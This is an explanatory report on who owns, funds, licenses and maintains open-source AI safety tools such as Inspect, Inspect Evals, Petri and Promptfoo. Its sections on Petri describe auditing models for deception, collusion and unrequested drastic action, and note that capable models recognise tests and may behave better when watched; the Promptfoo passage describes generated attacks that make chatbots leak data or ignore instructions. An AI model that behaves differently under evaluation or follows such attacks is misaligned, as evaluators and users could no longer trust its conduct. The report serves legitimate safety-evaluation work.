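# Governance of open-source AI safety tools: licences, upkeep, accountability and software that generates research

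## What are open-source AI safety tools, and who relies on them?

Open-source AI safety tools are programs for testing AI models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, studying how models work inside, or carrying out safety research. Their makers publish the code so that anyone can read, run and change it. Government institutes and AI companies write some of these tools, and many others come from small groups of researchers and volunteers. One of the most widely used is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, released in May 2024.

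This report covers only the tools used to test AI models for safety. Arguments about "open-source AI" are usually about whether a company should publish its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that anyone who has them can use to run the model. Testers need the tools whether or not the weights are published, and they can run the same Inspect script on a closed model through its owner's online service or on an open model on their own machine.

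### How an open-source project works

Inspect Evals, for example, is a public collection of evaluations, or evals, that run on Inspect. Each eval is a set of tasks plus a way of scoring the answers, and it measures what a model can do or how it behaves. The code is kept on the website GitHub in a repository, a public folder that stores every file and the history of every change. Anyone may copy the repository, and a copy that its new owner develops separately is called a fork. Only a few people, the maintainers, may change the original. They fix faults, answer users and decide which outside changes go in. Anyone else makes the change in a copy and opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the altered lines beside the old ones for a maintainer to accept, send back or refuse.

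Arcadia Impact, a London organisation under contract to UK AISI, does most of this work for Inspect Evals. It aims to answer a new pull request within three days and each follow-up within 24 hours. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by three of its staff, describes the parts of the review beyond reading the code. Contributors run strong models on part of the new test and compare the scores with those its original authors published. A gap of more than 5% calls for an investigation. Such gaps are fairly common because test authors tend to leave out settings that affect the score. Somebody also reads the logs, since the final score alone can't distinguish a broken tool from an incapable model. To limit costs, contributors often check a random sample of the tasks, capped at $100 or at 10 to 20% of the data.

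Almost every program needs other people's software to run, and each piece of that software is called a dependency. Some of the hacking tests in Inspect Evals, for instance, need Inspect Cyber, a layer that UK AISI built on top of Inspect so that test writers would not each have to write the same set-up code. When a dependency changes, a test that uses it can change too. Arcadia Impact reports that some evaluations stopped working after a new major version from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and that others can start behaving differently without anyone noticing.

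Users usually guard against such changes by pinning a commit, which is one saved state of a repository with its own identifier. They then get exactly that state, however much the project changes afterwards. For example, according to its page, Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a set of security tests, fetches part of its data from a pinned commit of PurpleLlama, the repository where Meta keeps the originals, so that two people running the tests months apart get the same questions. However, a pinned copy also misses later repairs until someone updates the pin.

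### The kinds of tool

An evaluation framework such as Inspect is software for building and running many different tests. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, an evaluation consists of a dataset of questions with correct answers or grading guidance, solvers that get an answer out of the model, and a scorer that marks it. The documentation's worked example tests whether a model can keep track of what other people know. One item tells the model that Hannah moved a sweater from a bucket to the pantry and asks where Hannah will look for it; the target answer is "pantry". The solvers ask the model to reason step by step, collect its answer and then have it criticise that answer. Because the answer is free-form prose, a model also does the scoring. To test another company's model, the user changes a word or two in the command.

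Inspect Evals is another kind of tool, a collection of ready-made evaluations. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire, the creator of Inspect, complained that organisations had each kept their own versions of the same public tests, which meant duplicated work and no peer review. The collection opened in November 2024 with a few dozen tests. Abbas and colleagues counted more than 70 by mid-2025, and the number has since passed 200, on subjects from mathematics to the strength of a model's safeguards.

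Automated auditing tools generate test conversations as they run instead of using a fixed list of questions. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has since handed to the non-profit Meridian Labs. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation to test, such as several AI agents being tempted to collude or a model coming across private information that would clear somebody of blame. An "auditor" model acts out the situation over many turns, playing the user and making up the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. A "judge" model then reads the whole transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action that nobody asked for.

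For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran 181 seed instructions with two different auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each model. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores for each model. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are useful for comparing models on the same seeds. They mean little on their own because they depend on how many of the seeds could provoke the trait being measured, a number the researchers call largely arbitrary.

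Petri's main weakness is that capable models often recognise the situation as a test and may behave better as a result. The researchers added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and they rewrote many seeds by hand. Together, the two changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. After the changes, several models also took less unprompted initiative, and the transcripts suggested that this was because the more realistic temptations were easier to miss. A lower misbehaviour score after such a change therefore need not mean that the model behaves better.

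Red-teaming tools attack a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. Promptfoo is a common choice among software companies. A developer describes an application, such as a customer-service chatbot, and Promptfoo generates messages meant to make the application leak private data or ignore its instructions, then sends them and grades the replies. Promptfoo is mostly for finding weaknesses in a product, unlike Petri, which is mostly for questions about a model's character.

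Researchers use interpretability libraries to study how models work internally. With TransformerLens, a researcher can load a language model with public weights, feed it a sentence, and record the numbers that pass between its layers. To investigate what a particular component does, the researcher can also overwrite some of those numbers and see how the output changes.

The newest kind of tool is research-generation software, in which AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results with little or no human work. The standard example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in 2024. It produces a finished paper with conclusions, whereas the other tools produce measurements that users have to interpret themselves.

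These categories overlap because many of the other tools run on the frameworks. The extensions UK AISI lists for Inspect include a program from the research group Transluce for searching through transcripts, one from Hugging Face for running evaluations on rented hardware, and Petri.

### Who uses them

Governments are among the heaviest users. UK AISI runs many of its own tests of frontier models on Inspect, which comes from a British ministry's repository. The equivalent US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI also used Inspect for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model. Staff ran the tests of autonomous work with Inspect's built-in agent, used the Inspect version of a science test called FrontierScience, and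 rewrote ExploitBench, a test of software exploitation, to run on Inspect.

Companies use the tools when deciding what to say about a new model. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

Independent evaluators also rely on these tools. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and a METR staff member calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, replaced its own framework with Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks as less control over design, slower delivery of the features the team wanted, and weeks of work to move old tests across. The benefits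 were easier sharing with partners and features that would have taken the team months to build, such as secure sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a running program can reach). Apollo decided to switch after a three-month trial, confident that Inspect's developers, on whom it would now depend, would maintain the software "for at least a few years".

Individuals, many of them beginners, also rely on these tools. Michael Schmatz of UK AISI values Inspect Evals partly for the examples it gives people writing their first evaluation, and a member of Harvard's AI safety student group praised how quickly maintainers reviewed contributions.

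Most of this evidence comes from the tools' makers, who gathered the testimonials for a release announcement or, in Arcadia Impact's case, a funding request. The testimonials are good evidence that the named organisations use the tools, since their staff signed them, but they give little indication of how many others do. Organisations do not always use a tool to produce their published figures. According to Arcadia Impact, testers also run its evaluations to check that their equipment works with a new model, or to make sense of an odd result from another test.

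### From volunteers to a government report

Volunteers do much of the work on Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact organises five-week cohorts in which one project manager oversees five to ten engineers. Each engineer writes a plan for converting a published test to Inspect, has the manager and a peer review it, writes the code, and checks a partner's work in return. Other volunteers contribute outside the cohorts. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* describes how one of them rewrote a test of how often AI agents act unethically in pursuit of a goal. The contributor hoped evaluators would run the test on each new generation of models if it were easier to use. The maintainers accepted the pull request.

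The same repository includes a hacking test called Cybench, which is open to the same kind of pull request. Its tasks come from "capture the flag" contests, where teams of security specialists break into deliberately weak systems to find a hidden string of text. Researchers at Stanford University collected 40 tasks from four professional-level contests and recorded how long the first human team took to solve each one, from under ten minutes to many hours. They published the code, although software that tests hacking skill can also help hackers. They reasoned that their tests had revealed no significant risk and that publication would do security more good than harm.

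Cybench was in the first batch of Inspect Evals. According to Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the version there now has 39 tasks because the maintainers removed one in March 2026 over a licence concern. Anybody can install it with one line of text.

American officials were using Cybench by the end of 2024. In a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the US side had altered the public code, fixed faults in some of the tasks and moved the benchmark onto agents built with Inspect, which suggests that it started from the Stanford original. The US side gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, against 35% for the best of the models it was compared with. By September 2025 the starting point had evidently changed. Schmatz wrote, in support of Arcadia Impact's funding request, that CAISI had based its Cybench on "the public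 fork in Inspect Evals". That statement is the only evidence for the link, though Schmatz works on UK AISI's cyber testing team and was in a position to know.

That month CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 19 benchmarks that included Cybench. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Cybench scores that NIST later published in an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, are more mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40.0, but Anthropic's Opus 4 scored only 46.9. On CVE-Bench, the other hacking test in the same table, GPT-5 scored 65.6 and Opus 4 scored 66.7, against 36.7 for V3.1. Lutnick's claim also rested on many tests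 outside hacking, some of them private.

CAISI now files Cybench under "historical" benchmarks and uses harder ones for new models, but Cybench results still feed into its chart of hacking ability over time. To draw the chart, CAISI uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, with the chance of success depending only on the difference between the two. A task that no model could solve because its files were broken would be rated as very hard.

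## Who runs these tools, and who pays for their upkeep?

When a Cybench task has broken files, someone has to notice, repair them and publish a corrected version. Whether that happens depends on who has the right to release new versions, who pays for the work, and who decides what to build or fix next. For many safety tools, these are different people.

### Kinds of owner

Inspect is the main tool that a government controls. Its code is in a British ministry's GitHub account, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that writes software for evaluating AI. According to UK AISI, JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is also a founder at Meridian.

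Control over the code is separate from control over what users receive. Most people install Inspect from PyPI, the public index of packages for the Python programming language, and get the newest version that someone with upload rights has put there. PyPI lists a package under an account when the account holder may upload new versions of it. One person's account lists twelve packages, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and several of Meridian's tools, so that person can release software for both a ministry and a nonprofit. Other people may also have upload rights to these packages.

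AI companies own other tools. Meta, for example, maintains PurpleLlama, the source of the security tests in *CyberSecEval 4*. Unlike most other owners, a company can pay engineers out of its ordinary budget, but the tool may make the models that the company sells look bad. Nonprofits such as Meridian have no models to sell, but they depend on grants and contracts, which can be short. The one that paid for Inspect Evals in autumn 2025 lasted three months.

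University researchers write many of the tests, as Stanford's did with Cybench, but they have little reason to maintain them for other people. According to Arcadia Impact, authors rarely design a test for high-stakes uses, such as checking a model before its release, and they gain too little from the slow work of making it reliable enough. Universities can also host shared projects. The University of Edinburgh is one of three hosts of the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group that wrote a common format for recording evaluation results, which CAISI has adopted. The charity Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard, less than a year's pay for many software engineers.

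Some tools belong to one person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions*, a list of add-ons, lists Inspect MLflow, which records the details of experiments, under a single developer, Debu Sinha. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the first version of the interpretability library TransformerLens and later handed its upkeep to other maintainers. Users of a one-person tool depend on somebody being willing to take over its upkeep.

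### Petri goes to a nonprofit

Petri came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Anthropic controlled it for its first seven months. This was awkward because the tool also compares models from competing companies. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026, when it announced version 3.0. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May. Anthropic said people would more readily see Petri's results as "neutral and credible" if no AI company controlled the tool.

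Meridian now has the release rights, since Petri's code is in its GitHub account, and has taken over the roadmap and development. Anthropic announced the changes in version 3.0 as its own, so Meridian's Petri follows plans that Anthropic at least helped to make. One change separated the auditor model's code from the tested model's, so that users can change one without changing the other. Another connected Petri, which covers many behaviours, to Bloom, an Anthropic tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Meridian has since published its own version of Bloom. Its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, links to the original, which is in a separate GitHub account.

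Outsiders can't easily tell who pays for this. In its announcement, Anthropic named no funders or directors of Meridian and gave no terms for the transfer, such as whether it will pay for further work on Petri or how long Meridian has agreed to continue. Meridian works with UK AISI on Inspect, so the British government may fund part of what Meridian does, but developing software together doesn't prove there is a contract.

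These gaps matter because Anthropic compared the transfer with its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Many member companies fund the Linux Foundation, so it is hard for any one of them to dictate to it. If a single donor funded most of Meridian's work, that donor could influence Petri without owning it.

The transfer of Petri to Meridian stops Anthropic from changing the shared version on its own. A researcher who proposes a seed instruction that makes Claude look bad now needs approval from Meridian's maintainers instead of Anthropic's. But Anthropic's published results are no more independent than before if its own staff still run Petri on Claude and choose the seeds, the auditor and the judge, because the scores depend heavily on those choices.

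One of the new features may even favour model developers over outside testers. An add-on called Dish makes Petri's tests more realistic by using the model's real system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it) and its real scaffold (the software around the model that helps it pursue a goal). Outsiders have these only if the developer shares them, so the developer may be the only one able to run the most realistic Petri test of its model.

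### Promptfoo goes to an AI company

Promptfoo went the other way, from an independent company to part of one of the largest developers of AI models. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded it in 2024, and its investors included Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had 23 staff and 130,000 monthly active users by then. Neither side gave a price in its announcement. The sale was still subject to conditions then, but Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI.

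OpenAI owns the company that releases Promptfoo, so it pays the staff and has the final say over the roadmap. It plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI "coworkers", so that security tests are a standard part of the product. OpenAI also promised to keep building the open-source project, and Promptfoo's founders promised that it would keep supporting models from many companies.

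There are some reasons to believe these promises. Promptfoo's programmers now have a richer employer, and large customers often use models from several companies, so a tool that tested only OpenAI's would be less useful to them. But neither promise has an end date, a minimum number of staff or an outside body that could enforce it. OpenAI could keep the public version going, put the best new tests only into Frontier, and still claim to have kept its word.

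Support for competitors' models could also get worse without anyone deciding to drop it. When Anthropic or Google changes its service, somebody at Promptfoo has to update the code that connects to it, and OpenAI now decides how urgent that is.

Another worry is that OpenAI could train its models to resist the particular attacks that Promptfoo uses. The sale changed little here, because Promptfoo's methods were already public in the open-source version. The more practical problem is for customers who use Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, since OpenAI now owns the test. They can at least read the code, or pay someone to read it.

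### The right to fork

Users who lose trust in a tool's owner can fork the tool. A permissive licence such as MIT lets anyone copy, change and republish the code without asking the owner, as long as they keep the copyright notice. An owner who later wants a stricter licence can apply it only to new versions. In 2023 HashiCorp did this with Terraform, a program for setting up servers, and several companies that relied on Terraform continued the last open version as OpenTofu. Dawn Foster, a consultant who writes the blog Fast Wonder, calls such moves by companies "rug pulls".

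The possibility of a fork can restrain an owner even if nobody makes one, because an owner who drives users away also loses their bug reports and code. The threat is stronger when it comes from an organisation with engineers. METR, which already contributes code to Inspect, could probably maintain its own copy for years, but a student writing a thesis could not.

A fork is a poor substitute for a good owner, even for a large organisation. The fork has the code but lacks the people who understand it, and the old owner keeps the package name. If the public version of Promptfoo declined, a fork would need engineers to do the work of some of those 23 staff, and it would then have to persuade 130,000 monthly users to install a package with an unfamiliar name.

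Forks also make safety tests less useful as a common measure. If half of Petri's users moved to a fork that judged transcripts differently, the two halves could no longer compare results. Allaire started Inspect Evals to end a milder version of this problem, duplicate copies of public tests.

### Too few hours for Inspect Evals

The growth of Inspect Evals gives some idea of how much work a shared collection needs. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples to accompany Inspect, and held more than 90 evaluations by September 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. Those 120 contain over 200 separate tasks, which probably explains why UK AISI gives a larger number.

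UK AISI has been the main funder. In January 2025 it first contracted Arcadia Impact to run the collection, and by September Arcadia Impact had delivered work worth about £110,000. Arcadia Impact also spent some of its own money on contractors. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for the coordination of the volunteer cohorts, according to Abbas and colleagues.

Volunteers share the paid staff's work but also add to it, because somebody has to review what they write. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff instead of 1.5. But UK AISI had budget problems, and a new rule required the contract to cover 20% value-added tax as well. The £53,000 that Arcadia Impact expected for September to November paid for the equivalent of only 1.2 full-time staff.

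Arcadia Impact estimated from its past records that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' work to meet its target response times for pull requests and bug reports more than 80% of the time. It was on course to have fewer than 45. These are probably weekly figures, since 1.2 full-time staff work about 45 hours a week. The estimate left out growth in demand and the urgent requests that prominent users sometimes want answered within about 24 hours.

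An organisation asking for money has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Users' opinions are also mixed. The testimonials in the funding request praise quick reviews, but Arcadia Impact's broader research found that slow responses were a significant problem for users and contributors. Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers in June 2025, and in September it received detailed comments from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Some users did not trust the collection's versions of the tests and ran their own checks, which took time that a shared collection is supposed to save.

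To fill the gap, Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. That would raise its three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three staff. At the same rate, a full year would cost about £360,000. Without the money, Arcadia Impact expected either to cut engineers' hours, so that most reviews and bug fixes would "essentially come to a halt", or to lose much of the management that kept the engineers on the right tasks.

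The team it was trying to keep was mostly part-time. Of the six people it listed, only the technical lead, Jay Bailey, planned to work 40 hours a week. He had spent 20 months at UK AISI. The others planned to work between 4 and 30 hours, and several had other jobs or were studying.

The project reached its funding target. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget that Manifund lets him distribute, and Nanda gave the last $20,000, though he noted that evaluations were not his field. Both wanted a larger funder to take over, and Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

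Hobbhahn's organisation uses Inspect, and one of the part-time engineers on Inspect Evals was also contracting with Anthropic. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they mean that people who work on a tool may have ties to AI companies even when the tool is formally independent of them.

### The collection closes to new code

Arcadia Impact no longer maintains Inspect Evals. The package description *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released with the 23 November version, lists the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. Arcadia Impact appears there only as an early contributor, along with UK AISI and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The repository is still in the British ministry's GitHub account, and the package still lists UK AISI as its author. The description has no information about who pays Generality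 Labs.

The biggest change came on 8 May 2026, when Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep their evaluations in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to them. After a few automated checks, the evaluation appears in a public list called the register. Users install it directly from the author's repository. The 120 or so evaluations already in the collection stay there.

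The maintainers explain their reasons in Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Users want an evaluation to give the same results next year as it does today, which requires fixing the versions of its dependencies. But evaluations in a single package share dependencies, so a version that suits one can break another. Each evaluation can have its own isolated environment, but the maintainers found that this made the collection harder to use and work on.

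They also had to choose between careful checks and openness. Checking the quality of every submission thoroughly would have delayed contributors for a long time, and the maintainers did not think they could keep this up as the collection grew. They cite Helm, a tool for installing software on servers, whose public collection of packages also outgrew a single repository. Helm's maintainers replaced it with an index of packages that other people maintain.

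The register moves much of the upkeep to the evaluations' authors. A change to one evaluation can no longer break the rest, and a small team can list many more tests than it could maintain. But Arcadia Impact had argued for funding Inspect Evals because users would otherwise depend on unmaintained research code in individual repositories, and with the register the code is again in individual repositories. An author who finishes a doctorate or changes jobs may stop answering bug reports, and the register's maintainers don't have to step in. Users are still better off than before Inspect Evals existed, because they can find the tests in one place and run them all on the same framework.

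The maintainers also now accept pull requests for the older evaluations only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the log of a run that shows it, which the maintainers use to judge how serious the fault is and what caused it. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the description of an earlier version, contains the same rule.

The maintainers give no reason for it in either description. In Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* they still welcome bug fixes and do not mention approval. The guide's rules on AI hint at one possible reason. Contributors may use AI to write code, but a person must review and test it before submission. A pull request opened by an AI agent must stay marked as a draft until its owner has read it. Contributors must also answer human reviewers in their own words, because the maintainers don't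 want to talk to an AI that isn't labelled as one.

Maintainers would have little need for such rules if AI-written pull requests and replies were rare. But the approval rule could instead be due to a shortage of reviewers or a wish to limit who can alter tests that governments use.

### AI-written contributions at curl

Maintainers of other open-source software have been more open about how AI has affected their work. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, has given one of the fullest accounts. curl transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. No company owns it. Stenberg has worked on it full-time since 2019, and customers who buy support contracts pay for his time and for some of the other developers.

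The curl project used to run a bug bounty, paying people who reported real security flaws. During 2025 the maintainers received more and more worthless AI-generated reports, and they had to read each one before rejecting it. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He tried banning people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

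Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the junk had gone, but reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. The maintainers confirmed 15 to 16% of them as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the junk began. Many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

It is hard to say how much of this came from ending the payments, because AI models had improved in the meantime. The project had also moved its security reports to GitHub and then, on 1 March, back to HackerOne, which handles such reports for software makers. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again*.

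The better reports also added work, because maintainers can close a report once they have shown it is false, but for a real flaw they have to write a repair, find out when the fault first entered the code, publish an advisory and keep in touch with the person who found it. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day and had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on this work and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. He asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts, though he did not expect many to do so.

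The maintainers then took a break, accepting no vulnerability reports in July except from customers with paid support, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). They feared a flood when they reopened, but received only seven reports in the first week of August, one of which was a real flaw of low severity (curl, 2026). However, the release planned for 14 October had to fix 22 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one was serious enough for the team to bring the date forward by a few weeks. Since 26 October, Stenberg wrote, the project has insisted that people report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help, not only the few trusted people who can work on secret reports.

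Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. He had asked on social media and called the poll unscientific. People who had noticed nothing unusual also had less reason to reply. Even so, the projects include some of the most widely used software in the world.

Other projects have responded with rules like the one at Inspect Evals. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer, wrote a system called Vouch to deal with worthless AI-written pull requests. According to Willison's *Vouch*, only people whom a project's contributors have vouched for can propose changes, and contributors can also "denounce" someone to block them. Each project decides whom to trust.

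Rules like these save reviewers' time but disadvantage newcomers. Many of the tests in Inspect Evals came from volunteers, some of them beginners who learned from the reviews. A newcomer who wanted to contribute a test, as a volunteer did in *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, would now have to publish it separately and maintain it alone.

Asking for logs is a quicker filter, because maintainers can check a log that shows a test going wrong much faster than they can check a long, confident argument that it might. AI can also reduce reviewers' work, and at Inspect Evals a language model already does the first review of each pull request.

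These measures reduce the work but do not fund the rest. curl's customers have a reason to pay, since only they could get a flaw looked at in July. Governments and companies can use Inspect Evals for free. In 2025, CAISI's staff sent detailed comments on problems in Inspect Evals, but CAISI was not among the funders that Arcadia Impact named.

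## What do the licences permit, and can a licence require responsible use?

CAISI could build its tests on Inspect without paying anyone because Inspect has the MIT licence, which gives everyone permission in advance. Code is under copyright as soon as a person writes it, without registration, and only the owner may then copy, change or share it. A licence is the owner's standing permission for others to do some of these things, usually with conditions.

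Researchers sometimes post a paper's code and forget to add a licence. GitHub's terms let other users read a public repository and fork it within the site, but anyone who wants to put the code into another package needs the author's consent, unless an exception such as fair use applies. The maintainers of a collection like Inspect Evals may therefore have to write to an author who left the university years ago. The Inspect Evals maintainers removed one of the Cybench tasks because of a licence concern.

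### Permissive and copyleft licences

Inspect and Promptfoo both use the MIT licence, which allows people to sell the software. A rival of OpenAI could put Promptfoo into a closed commercial product, as long as it kept the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence is nearly as permissive. According to *License*, a summary by ML Anthology, which uses Apache 2.0, people who pass the software on must also state their significant changes, and they may not use the project's trademarks without permission. They may also use any patents that contributors hold on their contributions.

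Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, add a duty to share. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must license it under the GPL and make its source code available, and so must anyone who later distributes it. Hatta (2026) explains that version 3 defines source code broadly, as everything needed to generate, install, run and modify the program, including the scripts that control compilation. However, the duty applies only when the program is distributed. If an AI company rewrote a GPL evaluation tool and ran it privately on its own models, it would not have to share the new code, so copyleft could not force it to show how it had tested its models.

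Neither kind of licence limits what people use the software for. Version 2 of the GPL, which the file-sharing program ccbittorrent reproduces in its documentation, does not restrict running a program. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves licences as open source, has an Open Source Definition that excludes any licence barring the software from a field of use, such as business or genetic research. This rule was written to encourage companies to join in, out of concern about licences that looked open but shut out commercial users. It also has a practical reason. Inspect depends on many other packages, and if each package's author could ban a few uses, anyone running a test would have to obey all the bans at once.

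The GPL family of licences lets recipients remove extra restrictions. Lev Bannov, the chief executive of the office suite OnlyOffice, claimed that a fork called Euro-Office had broken OnlyOffice's licence, the AGPL, a GPL variant that also covers software people use over a network. LWN's *FSF clarifies its stance on AGPLv3 additional terms* reports that Krzysztof Siewicz of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the licence, replied that OnlyOffice had added restrictions incompatible with the AGPL and that anyone who received the code could remove them. If a developer built research-generation software on AGPL code and added a rule that users must disclose AI authorship, recipients could probably remove that rule too.

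### No warranty

Almost all of these licences also disclaim the authors' responsibility for the software. The MIT licence provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and excludes liability for any damages. In most countries, the law adds a promise that goods sold in a shop work, and the clause is there to stop a similar promise from attaching to the code. If a faulty scorer in an MIT-licensed test marks dangerous answers as safe, and a company releases a model based on the result, the licence gives the company no claim against the people who wrote the scorer.

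Few volunteers would publish their code without this protection. But it means that a licence is no evidence of quality, because a test that governments rely on comes with no guarantee, just like a student's weekend project. Some laws override such clauses, as a later section explains.

### Use-restricted licences

Some developers want to share their code but forbid harmful uses of it. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) Initiative publishes sample licences that forbid a list of uses, such as surveillance and crime prediction, and allow all others. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this general kind, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

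One project's adaptation of the source code version, reproduced in Rust Digger's *Responsible AI Source Code License*, illustrates how such a licence works. Users who pass the software on must include the licence and write its restrictions into any agreement covering the software. If a user breaks the terms, the owner may end the licence, demand that the user destroy every copy, and post a notice of the violation on the owner's website for ten years. As drafted, the notice would name the owner as the violator, presumably by mistake. The licence also has the usual no-warranty clause and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing" the software.

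Sakana AI adapted a licence from this family for The AI Scientist, its research-generation software. The first version was originally under Apache 2.0, as press reports said in 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *The AI Scientist*, an entry in an index of public repositories, still listed that licence when the index last checked, on 3 December 2024. By 30 April 2026, Star History's *SakanaAI/AI-Scientist*, a page that tracks the repository's popularity, listed it as "NOASSERTION", the label for a licence file that GitHub's software can't match to a standard text. Sakana had therefore changed the licence between those dates, most likely to the custom one it uses for the second version.

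AI Scientist-v2 comes with the "AI Scientist Source Code License". According to Hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, a software developer's review, anyone who publishes something the system generated is legally required to disclose that an AI wrote it. Skila AI's *SakanaAI/AI-Scientist-v2*, a directory entry, adds that the repository supplies wording for the disclosure.

As with Terraform, the new licence did not apply to older copies. By December 2024 users had already made 1,167 forks of the first version, and the forks' owners can keep using and sharing that code without having to disclose anything. The README of one public fork, *The AI Scientist* on GitHub, warns users to run the program in a container because it executes AI-written code, but does not mention disclosure.

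People can also get the terms wrong. SourceForge, which mirrors other people's projects, lists v2 under the MIT licence in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2026). A mirror can't grant rights that belong to Sakana, but a user who trusted the label would not know about the duty. Sakana AI may add to the confusion, since in 2026 it still described its earlier versions as "open-source releases". If the custom licence keeps its parent's list of forbidden uses, v2 does not meet the Open Source Definition.

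### A paper without the disclosure

Suppose a doctoral student runs v2 overnight. Hoangyell puts the cost at $15 to $20 for the experiments and about $5 for the writing. The licence requires a statement that an AI wrote the paper, but the student leaves it out and submits the paper to a journal as their own work, perhaps because they fear that reviewers would be prejudiced against it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* favours openness about AI-written work but acknowledges that disclosure could bias people against it. When Sakana tested v2's papers at a workshop, reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

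Only the copyright owners, here Sakana and perhaps outside contributors, can enforce the licence. The journal and the readers the paper misleads are not parties to it. The journal could still reject or retract the paper under its own rules, such as the disclosure of AI use at submission that the medical editors' guidance, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, requires.

Sakana might not have a strong case. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court let a developer of free model-railway software sue for copyright infringement after a company copied his files without the credits that the licence required. The student, however, copied Sakana's code with permission and then left a required sentence out of a paper. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if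 the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Leaving out the sentence copied none of Sakana's code, so in the United States Sakana would probably have to sue for breach of contract instead. It would need to show that the student had accepted the terms, and it would struggle to show that it had lost any money.

Sakana would also have to find out, either by recognising the paper's style or by hearing about it from somebody. The downloaded program runs on the student's computer and sends its requests to the companies that supply the language models, not to Sakana. Sakana has more control over its hosted service, because it can see who is using the service and because Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers what customers do with the output as well as what they put in.

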